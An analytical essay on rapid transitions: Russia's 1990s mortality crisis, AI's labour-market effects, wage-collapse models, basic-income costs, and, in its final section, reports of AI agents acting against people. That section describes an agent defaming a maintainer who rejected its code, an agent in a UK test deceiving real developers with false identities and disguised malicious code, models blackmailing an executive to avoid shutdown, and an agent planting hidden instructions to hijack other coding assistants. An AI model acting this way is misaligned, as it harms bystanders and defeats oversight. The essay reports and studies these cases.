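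IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* reports that men's life expectancy fell in all of Europe's former communist countries during the first years of reform. Central Europe began to recover between 1991 and 1993 and the Baltic states in 1995 and 1996, but health in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus remained precarious until the mid-2000s.

The Economist cited Poland at the time as evidence against the theory that privatisation raised death rates, as the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts. The Czech Republic is a better counterexample, because Poland freed prices quickly but was slow to sell its large firms. Stuckler and his co-authors found no significant link between privatisation and deaths in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to at least one social organisation, which might explain the Czech case. But this finding came from the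 same country data that their critics had found unreliable.

Neither Poland nor the Czech Republic had been through Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, so their contrast with Russia also fits the alcohol explanation. The Baltic states are more informative because they went through the campaign, the Soviet collapse and rapid reform. The premature death rate of Latvian men rose from 1,090 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,773 in 1994, almost as high as Russia's. The Baltic states then recovered, while Russia had another currency crisis in 1998 and its death rate climbed to 16.4 per thousand by 2003. The campaign had ended 15 years earlier, so it is unlikely to explain that second rise.

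The common comparison with China is less useful here. China's reforms began in 1978 and went ahead in stages under a government that stayed in control. Because they were both slower and more orderly than Russia's, they cannot show whether speed or disorder mattered.

Speed alone, then, did not produce a crisis on the Russian scale. In Russia several crises overlapped, and the state could not reliably pay wages, keep order or control what people drank. The evidence from the 20 towns suggests that moving faster under those conditions made the crisis somewhat worse.

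### How far the case carries over to AI

None of these researchers was writing about AI, so applying their findings to it is an extrapolation. But Azarova, Irdam and their colleagues hoped their work would help governments through future periods of rapid political and economic change.

The largest difference is that Russia's economy shrank, leaving less to share out, while a rapid AI transition would probably make the economy grow, perhaps enormously. A government could then, in principle, support everyone who lost work.

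But more wealth might not have prevented most of the Russian deaths. Infants usually suffer early when food and basic care run short, yet infant mortality fell. In the 20 towns, relatives reported that only 2 to 3% of the men had often or sometimes gone without necessities in the 1990s. Memories of hardship fade, and the towns were not typical of Russia, but these findings suggest a monthly payment would have solved only part of the problem. Men who were not working had a 40% higher death rate than unskilled manual workers, although some were probably out of work because they were already ill.

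The most obvious similarity between Russia's transition and a rapid AI transition is lost livelihoods. When a town's only employer closes, everyone who worked there looks for a new job at the same time, as people would in an occupation that AI took over all at once. Losing a job is worse when services depend on it, as health insurance does for many Americans.

A rapid AI transition could weaken the state in a different way. Russian towns inherited clinics and nurseries without the money to run them. In an AI transition the money would exist, but a few companies might own much of it, and a government that relied on taxing wages could lose revenue. In Russia, ownership also passed quickly to insiders while the rules were still unsettled. If the gains from AI went to a few owners in the same way, redistributing them later could be difficult.

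Having more political say did not reliably protect people either. Bhattacharya and his co-authors estimate that the anti-alcohol campaign was preventing about 400,000 deaths a year, and its unpopularity was one reason the party dropped it. Vodka was killing Russians in the early 1990s, when they were gaining political freedom, and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that officials kept it cheap because they feared a public backlash.

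Heavy drinking already made Russia vulnerable before the transition began. In another country, a similar upheaval might do harm through opioids or guns, or might do much less harm. The Russian death toll is therefore a poor forecast for any other country, but it shows that a peacetime transition can kill more than 1% of a population within four years. Russian men's life expectancy did not return to its 1989 level until 2013.

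## Jobs and income since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have been looking for its effect on jobs since. They have found no sign that AI has put large numbers of people out of work. Young people seem to find it harder to get a first job in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, but economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

### The US labour market in late 2026

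US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4%. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October. That was up from 9,700 a month in 2025, but about half the 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024.

US unemployment has stayed low partly because fewer people are competing for work. The labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). Economists cite retirements and tighter immigration, and some think the US now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, whereas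 it would probably be rising if AI were making people give up looking.

Average hourly pay rose 3% over the year, before inflation. The economy grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Fast growth with weak pay resembles the Engels' pause in industrial Britain, but one quarter is too short to establish a pattern. AI is also creating some jobs. After cutting jobs in 2025, factories added 101,000 workers and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of the boom in building data centres.

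Census Bureau data suggests that most US firms still don't use AI. The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 3.7% did in September 2023, according to the think tank Employ America. The bureau changed the question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so earlier and later figures are not comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. A firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. With adoption this low, national job totals can't show much about what would happen if most firms relied heavily on AI.

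### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals can easily hide harm to a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such harm in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The study followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

They sorted workers by age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI. For their main measure of exposure, they used ratings generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how much a language model could help with each of an occupation's tasks. They ranked the occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed, while cleaners and construction workers are not.

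Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

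This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Their base pay hardly changed relative to other workers' pay, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where, according to data published by Anthropic, people mainly use its Claude models to do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves. This makes AI a more plausible cause, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this difference.

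The payroll records are good for detecting a recent change in a small group of workers but much worse for identifying its cause. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, such as employing more graduates. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points in one version of the analysis, and it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills or prospects, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

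The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They had lost only the first 13 by late 2022, so a return to normal could explain that part of the fall but not the 17 points that followed.

The result may not hold for the whole country. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell only 2 points behind, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found similar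 jobs at smaller firms outside the sample. The three economists' summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), warns against treating any single study as definitive.

Government payroll records provide some support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares the industries most exposed to AI in each state with the others. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. These records do not depend on which firms buy ADP's services, but they group people by industry, so a bank's young analysts and security guards count as equally exposed.

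### Is remote work the real cause?

Most jobs that AI can help with are jobs people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have therefore mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. When they ranked occupations by exposure to each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners because beginners are harder to supervise at a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely see.

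The two economists collected 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They first looked at AI and remote work separately. The share of new hires going to junior workers fell by around 5 percentage points more in occupations with high exposure to either one than in occupations with low exposure.

When the same analysis included both remote work and AI, the remote-work effect stayed about the same, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Even adding a single yes-or-no variable for remote work made the AI effect statistically insignificant. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, even compared with others that had a similar mix of occupations.

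For scale, the paper compares financial analysts with construction carpenters, who can work from home much less easily. By 2025, about one in 20 new financial analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior workers, relative to carpentry.

The initial drop in junior hiring also fits the timing of remote work better than that of AI. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*, although their jobs are less exposed to AI.

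Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, is not convinced by the study. He told Fortune (2026) that it has only indirect measures of remote work and even weaker ones of AI use. He doesn't think AI is the cause either, because employers tell him it is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce the remote-work result with their payroll data. Adjusting for remote work narrowed their 18-point gap only to 15 points. They also found slower growth in young people's employment in exposed jobs that can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams defined junior workers differently and used different sources, which may explain the disagreement. The other team used online profiles, which some workers don't post, and Brynjolfsson's team used payroll records that cover only employers using ADP.

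Lambert and Schindler acknowledge a further limit of their design. They measured the split between junior and senior hires up to 2025, so they would not have detected a fall in hiring that affected both equally. Their result therefore leaves open whether AI has reduced hiring overall, or will do so as it improves.

AI is probably one cause of the decline in entry-level hiring, because the gap has kept widening and is largest where people hand tasks over to AI. AI can't have caused the first part of the decline, which began before it was in use. None of these studies can yet show how much of the rest AI caused.

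### Studies that find little or no effect

A September 2026 working paper by Robert Fairlie and J. Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). This is evidence against a large rise in joblessness, but unemployment figures miss other kinds of harm. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a bar counts as employed, and one who stays at university to avoid the job market usually doesn't count as unemployed. The finding is therefore compatible with the gap in the payroll data.

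Recent graduates have also had a higher unemployment rate than other workers, but Employ America points out that this was already true just before the pandemic. The gap then widened from early 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, so its size does not measure AI's effect. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis which found that unemployment among young graduates rose as remote jobs became more common, and that AI did not explain the rise.

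In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark whether they and their employers used chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found almost no effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

This is strong evidence that early chatbots had little effect on the earnings of people who already had these jobs, because the economists knew who used AI rather than guessing from job titles. But a survey of workers in an occupation leaves out people who never got into it, and the data end before AI agents were widely used.

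Evidence from other countries is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite an International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies, which found that job adverts fell in occupations exposed to AI relative to others after ChatGPT's release. Adverts for junior jobs did not fall significantly more than those for senior jobs. Another group found a negative but statistically insignificant link between AI exposure and young people's employment in Germany, and mainly blamed the recession.

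Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger effect on beginners. Of the large firms in the information economy, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners. The answers did not support the researchers' prediction that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise AI.

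The study also included an experiment in which each manager imagined needing more capacity for entry-level work that was either routine or required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the more complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are stated intentions about imaginary jobs, and firms may act differently when they face real wages and software prices. Still, the results suggest that people will keep their jobs longest where tasks are hard to specify and check.

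### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In all of these studies, AI could do only part of most people's work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what happens to wages if AI can eventually do every task people can, which is what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means here.

They treat all work as a set of small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do the simpler tasks and, over time, more complex ones. The economy needs every kind of task and can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited scan-reading still needs surgeons, who become more valuable if machines make scan-reading cheap and only people can operate.

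Automation therefore pushes wages both down and up. It moves people into a shrinking range of tasks, where they compete for work and their pay falls. It also makes the output of automated tasks plentiful, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the economy builds machines, including computers, compared with how quickly it automates tasks.

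The mathematics is simple in one version of the model. Let *s* be the share of tasks machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines) and L the amount of labour. If productivity is 1 and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, meaning that firms can swap one task for another only with difficulty, then:

output = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

wage = ((1 − s) × output / L)²

These equations apply while some tasks still need people and there is enough capital for machines to do all the tasks they can, which requires K/L to be at least s/(1 − s). With labour fixed at 1, some round numbers illustrate how wages behave:

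| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 16 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 16 | 16.5 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| 100% | 64 | 65 | 1 |

If machines go from doing half of all tasks to three quarters while capital stays the same, the wage falls from 2.6 to 1.5. If capital also quadruples, the wage rises to 6.6, because people are now the bottleneck in a much larger economy. Automating another 15% of all tasks without adding capital then cuts the wage by more than half, even though people still do a tenth of the tasks.

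Once machines can do everything, people are no longer a bottleneck. A unit of labour does the same work as a unit of capital, so output is K + L. Another worker adds as much as another machine, so no employer would pay the worker more than the machine costs. Quadrupling the capital again raises output from 17 to 65 but leaves the wage at 1. In Allen's model of industrial Britain, investment eventually raised wages because capital needed workers, whereas here capital can produce without them.

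The wage can also fall this low before full automation. If there are too few machines to do all the tasks that machines can do, some people have to do those tasks too and compete directly with them.

Korinek and Suh do not claim that a collapse is inevitable. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough complex tasks that only people can do. AI might also speed up innovation enough to make everyone, including workers, more productive, which would raise wages even after full automation. But if land or minerals limit growth, their owners could take a larger share and leave workers with less.

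A simple model like this also leaves out much of what makes job loss painful. Its workers are interchangeable and move to new tasks immediately, so nobody is unemployed. A real radiologist can't become a surgeon in a month. During a rapid transition, people could lose much of their income even while average wages were rising. Some customers, though, will want a human priest or nanny however good the machines are, and the basic model doesn't include such preferences.

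The model implies that good wages today are weak evidence about wages later. Pay could rise for years as AI improves, then fall quickly when AI takes over the last difficult tasks. The employment data since 2022 can't rule this out, because they come from the period when wages can still rise under the model.

### What a basic income would cost

The usual reply is that such a productive economy could support everyone without their having to work. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million US adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 10% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. If GDP doubled and the population stayed the same, the payments would take 5% of GDP, or they could double to $24,000 each and still take 10%. At the growth rate of the third quarter of 2026, GDP would take more than 16 years to double, but it could double much sooner in a rapid transition.

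A payment of $12,000 is not enough for most people to live on and is below the federal poverty guideline for a single person, about $16,000. The average private-sector employee earns $38.10 an hour and works 34.4 hours a week, or about $68,000 a year. Replacing that income for the roughly 164 million working Americans would cost about $11 trillion, which is 35% of GDP today and would be 17% if GDP doubled.

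Collecting the money may be harder than producing it. The federal government raises about $5 trillion a year, mostly from income and payroll taxes. It would need over 60% more revenue to pay everyone $12,000, though it could cut some existing benefits and tax back part of the payment from richer people. In the table above, wages make up 80% of output when machines do half the tasks, but only 6% when they do all of them and capital is 16. A government that relied on taxing wages would then have to tax capital instead, and owners can move some of their capital abroad.

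Doubling GDP doesn't double the supply of everything. AI might make medicine and entertainment very cheap while land in popular cities stays scarce. People who depend on a fixed payment could then afford far more of some things and still struggle to pay rent.

An economy twice as large could clearly afford a basic income, even a fairly generous one. But GDP figures can't show whether a state would keep paying people it no longer needed, because that depends on politics.

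### The OpenResearch cash trial

Starting in late 2020, OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants lived in Texas and Illinois, were between 21 and 40, and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000. The researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random, so later differences between the groups were probably due to the money.

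Eva Vivalt and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), found that the payments reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by 2 percentage points and their working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, which offset about an eighth of what they received.

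Recipients mostly used the free time for leisure. The researchers found no sign that they held out for better jobs, and no significant increase in education or training overall, though younger participants may have studied more. These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped the money would help people move into better work. They matter less for a future with little work to do, in which more leisure would be one of the aims.

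In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues report large improvements in recipients' stress and access to food during the first year, which then faded. By the second year, they could rule out even very small improvements in mental health. Surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health, although recipients used hospitals more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Three years may be too short for extra income to affect the physical health of people under 40.

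The payments were temporary, which probably affected how people behaved. Someone who gives up a career for three years may find it hard to return, so recipients had a good reason to keep working. If the payments had been permanent, more of them might have stopped, and they might also have made longer-term plans, such as having children or training for a new profession.

A trial with 1,000 recipients spread across two states also can't measure what happens when everyone gets the money. Landlords had no reason to raise rents, employers did not have to raise wages to attract staff, and nobody's taxes went up to fund the payments. The researchers could not observe how social life changes when most of the neighbours have stopped working too.

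Most importantly, the money came on top of wages people could still earn. If a payment didn't arrive, a recipient could look for more work. In an economy where machines did all the work, the payment would be most people's whole income, and they would have no job to fall back on if it stopped.

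## AI agents that acted against real people

In 2026, AI agents acted directly against particular people, apparently without anyone telling them to. Nobody was physically harmed in the two best-documented incidents. These matter mainly because they show how an agent may treat someone who obstructs its task.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library run faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted at the time that the account looked like an AI agent's. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a newly released program that lets people run agents on their own computers.

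Shambaugh turned the change down for two reasons, which he gives in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The matplotlib maintainers want a human involved in every contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Writing up the task had taken him longer than doing it himself would have.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words it had published about Shambaugh after researching him online. The post accused him of prejudice and got obvious facts wrong. Shambaugh took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

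Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. By his own rough estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post rather than his. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised.

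Shambaugh suffered fairly little harm, partly because he had already worked out that the author was an AI agent and so did not worry about an obsessive stranger who might turn violent. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he says he was never afraid. But he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." Someone without his background might have spent weeks wondering who hated them so much.

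### How much did the agent decide for itself?

The person who ran the agent left it running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a kind of social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words, and usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported that people were unhappy, the operator told it to "act more professional".

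OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character in a text file, which the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not stand down when it was right. The file contained no order to attack anyone, and under the heading "The Only Real Rule" it included an instruction not to be an "asshole". Users often need elaborate tricks to get past a model's safety training and make it behave badly, and Shambaugh was struck by how tame this file was in comparison.

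He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

MJ Rathbun's behavior suggests that it was an AI agent rather than a human posing as one. It was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It also researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have. A human impostor was still worth considering, because Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

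That evidence does much less to rule out an order from the operator, who could have given one in a short message during those first eight hours and is the only person with the agent's full logs. The case for autonomy therefore depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person with good reason to play down their own part. The agent's conduct also gives it some support. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to stir up trouble, and it said in a confused comment that it had received guidance only afterwards. Odds of three to one in favour of autonomy seem reasonable, but they are only a guess.

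Even if the agent acted alone, it isn't clear who made it so combative. Some lines in the file contain a human's spelling mistakes, while others read like AI prose. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the operator wrote some lines, the agent added others, and the operator then found the result too interesting to switch off.

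He also argues that whether the operator ordered the attack makes little difference to future victims. If the operator did, anyone can now have strangers researched and defamed cheaply and with little risk of discovery. If not, an agent did it unasked. He is right about the victims, but only an attack that nobody ordered would be evidence that agents attack people on their own.

### False identities in the British tests

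The second incident is much clearer on this point because the people running the agents recorded what the agents did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the machines and stopped the exercise within about an hour.

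AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reviews all 122 runs and finds that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

Some of the actions affected companies more than individuals. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, opened accounts with six companies that provide domain-name services or "tunnels" (links that make a private machine reachable from the internet) and got past four tests meant to block bots, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). But most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to deceive people.

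The agent targeted two software developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. One had an email address at a domain that also appeared in the records of the agent's test machine. The agent apparently concluded from this coincidence that the developer's free software project would lead it to the data. It offered the project harmful code disguised as a fix and emailed both developers under false names, sometimes with files meant to infect their computers.

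Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the harmful code and publicly warned the developer. The agent denied everything, then replaced the code with a new harmful version and claimed it had corrected an accidental mistake. It also used a second false identity to tell the developer that an independent reviewer had found nothing wrong. Excerpts from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, show that the agent planned to post this second opinion a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would not look coordinated.

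Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that he began to doubt his own judgement when two people contradicted him. He ran the code on an isolated system and asked Claude, a model from the company that had built the agent, to help him examine it. That confirmed his suspicion, and the developer refused the code.

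AISI found no real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects. For example, the agent briefly had access to the isolated system where a suspicious user ran its code. AISI also concedes that in several cases the agent came close to causing harm and was stopped by a watchful person rather than a technical barrier.

### Did the test cause the behaviour?

AISI had given the agents open internet access for the exercise so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's task description also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise.

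None of this fully explains what happened, because in some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. But AISI's results come from a few events under very unusual conditions, so they don't show how often an ordinary user's agent would do the same.

Experts consulted for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* drew different lessons from the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously because agents from several companies behave in similar ways, even though those companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging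 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases, across four companies, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the choice of victims. AISI asked the agents to attack a simulated network, but one agent decided on its own to lie to a student in Texas.

### Did the agent know the people were real?

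AISI could not tell at first whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's written reasoning contained conflicting evidence. At one stage it judged that GitHub, the site that hosted the developer's project, was probably "genuinely real", yet it appears to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

In October, AISI replayed the episode by giving Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and letting it continue. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would harm someone, and then went ahead. When it misjudged whether a target was real, it always mistook a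 real target for a simulated one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue the work.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. By that point the agent had already run into difficulties and come close to attacking, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often the model attacks people in general. The gap between models is more informative because it shows that they can differ greatly in the same situation.

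The replays leave some doubt about whether the model believed a real person was under attack. They were tests, and presumably nobody was, so the model might have correctly suspected this and treated the researchers' warnings as part of the scenario. But a model that admits an action would hurt someone and then takes it is dangerous even if it has private doubts, because it could have the same doubts when the person is real.

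Both sets of replays came from organisations with a stake in the result, since one had run the exercise and the other had built the model. AISI has said it intends METR to carry out an independent review, and the two were still settling its scope in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a separate attack, by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

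### Blackmail in an invented company

A year before these incidents, Anthropic had tested whether models would harm people to get their way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. In the best-known version, the model's goal is to promote American competitiveness. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a model that has a different goal, and that he is having an affair.

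Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to endanger people or use private information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

In another version, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving him to die.

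One objection is that the set-up was contrived, because the story presented the threat and the secret together and left almost no harmless way out. A model trained on millions of stories might treat the affair as a detail it was meant to use. Lynch and colleagues raised this problem themselves, called the lethal version extremely contrived, and knew of no such case in real use.

The researchers also sorted Claude Opus 4's answers by whether it wrote that it thought the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with a story. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

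Anthropic has since reported that none of its Claude models has resorted to blackmail in the same scenario since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. This is real progress on the behaviour measured, but the scenario is now famous and newer models are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 came later than Haiku 4.5, and its conduct towards Demir and the two developers suggests that a company can stop its models from blackmailing executives in one scenario without removing the wider tendency to act against people.

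The July incident also weakens the criticism that such scenarios are contrived. AISI had not planted a secret, a victim or a threat of shutdown, and the agent found its own victims on the basis of a coincidence.

### Harm as a means and hostility

One way to tell whether someone harms people as a means to something else or wants the harm itself is to see what happens when the harm stops being useful. A burglar who ties up a householder need not hate him and will usually leave once he has the silver, but someone with a grudge may come back the next day with nothing to gain.

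Mythos 5 lied to people as a means of completing its task. It turned to outsiders after its first attempts failed, chose them to get closer to the data, and told each lie to get the code approved. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment, models almost never blackmailed the executive unless he threatened to replace them or obstructed their goal.

Shambaugh's case comes closest to hostility. The post was personal, followed a refusal, and sounded spiteful. But spiteful writing is weak evidence that the agent wanted to hurt him, because language models learn from a great deal of angry human writing and can reproduce the style, especially when their instructions describe them as a programming god who never stands down. The agent stayed active for 51 hours after publishing the post, and in that time it apologised and did not attack him again. An agent set on hurting him would probably have continued.

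So these cases contain fairly good evidence that some AI agents give people's interests too little weight when those interests conflict with a task, but no good evidence that agents wish people harm. Giving people's interests too little weight is still bad treatment. Demir doubted his own judgement because of lies the agent told for a purpose, and knowing that it bore him no ill will would not have made him feel better.

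The difference matters more for prevention. An agent that harms people as a means has no reason to seek out people who aren't obstructing it, and giving it an easier legitimate way to reach its goal should make it less dangerous. But the number of people obstructing it depends on the task. An agent fixing a chart library runs into one volunteer at a time, while an agent running a company or a military campaign could run into thousands of people.

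### Is the misalignment "bounded"?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a more hopeful account of this kind of failure in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), written before the July incident. He describes current models as showing "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures stay related to the task the user set. A model may follow the letter of its instructions but miss their point, or, to finish the task, break rules that any sensible person would have taken for granted. But it generally doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

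If he is right, AI systems can supervise one another, with one model doing the work and a second checking it. Models that stick roughly to their separate jobs will not conspire to hide failures, so each extra check makes it more likely that someone learns of one. The checker can even be a stronger model than the worker. Two models with secret goals, by contrast, might cover for each other, and then adding more checkers would achieve nothing.

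The July incident fits this description well. Everything the agent did to Demir and the developers served the exercise AISI had set, and the incident was an extreme case of overeagerness.

The agents' behavior toward one another is harder to reconcile with Barak's argument. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and posted accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. These agents all had the same task, so they were not conspiring behind a checker's back, and Barak's argument still holds. But nobody had told them to work together, and their cooperation helped them break the rules. The agent that posted the messages also planted hidden instructions meant to take over other people's AI coding assistants, and even an entirely loyal checker can fall for such instructions.

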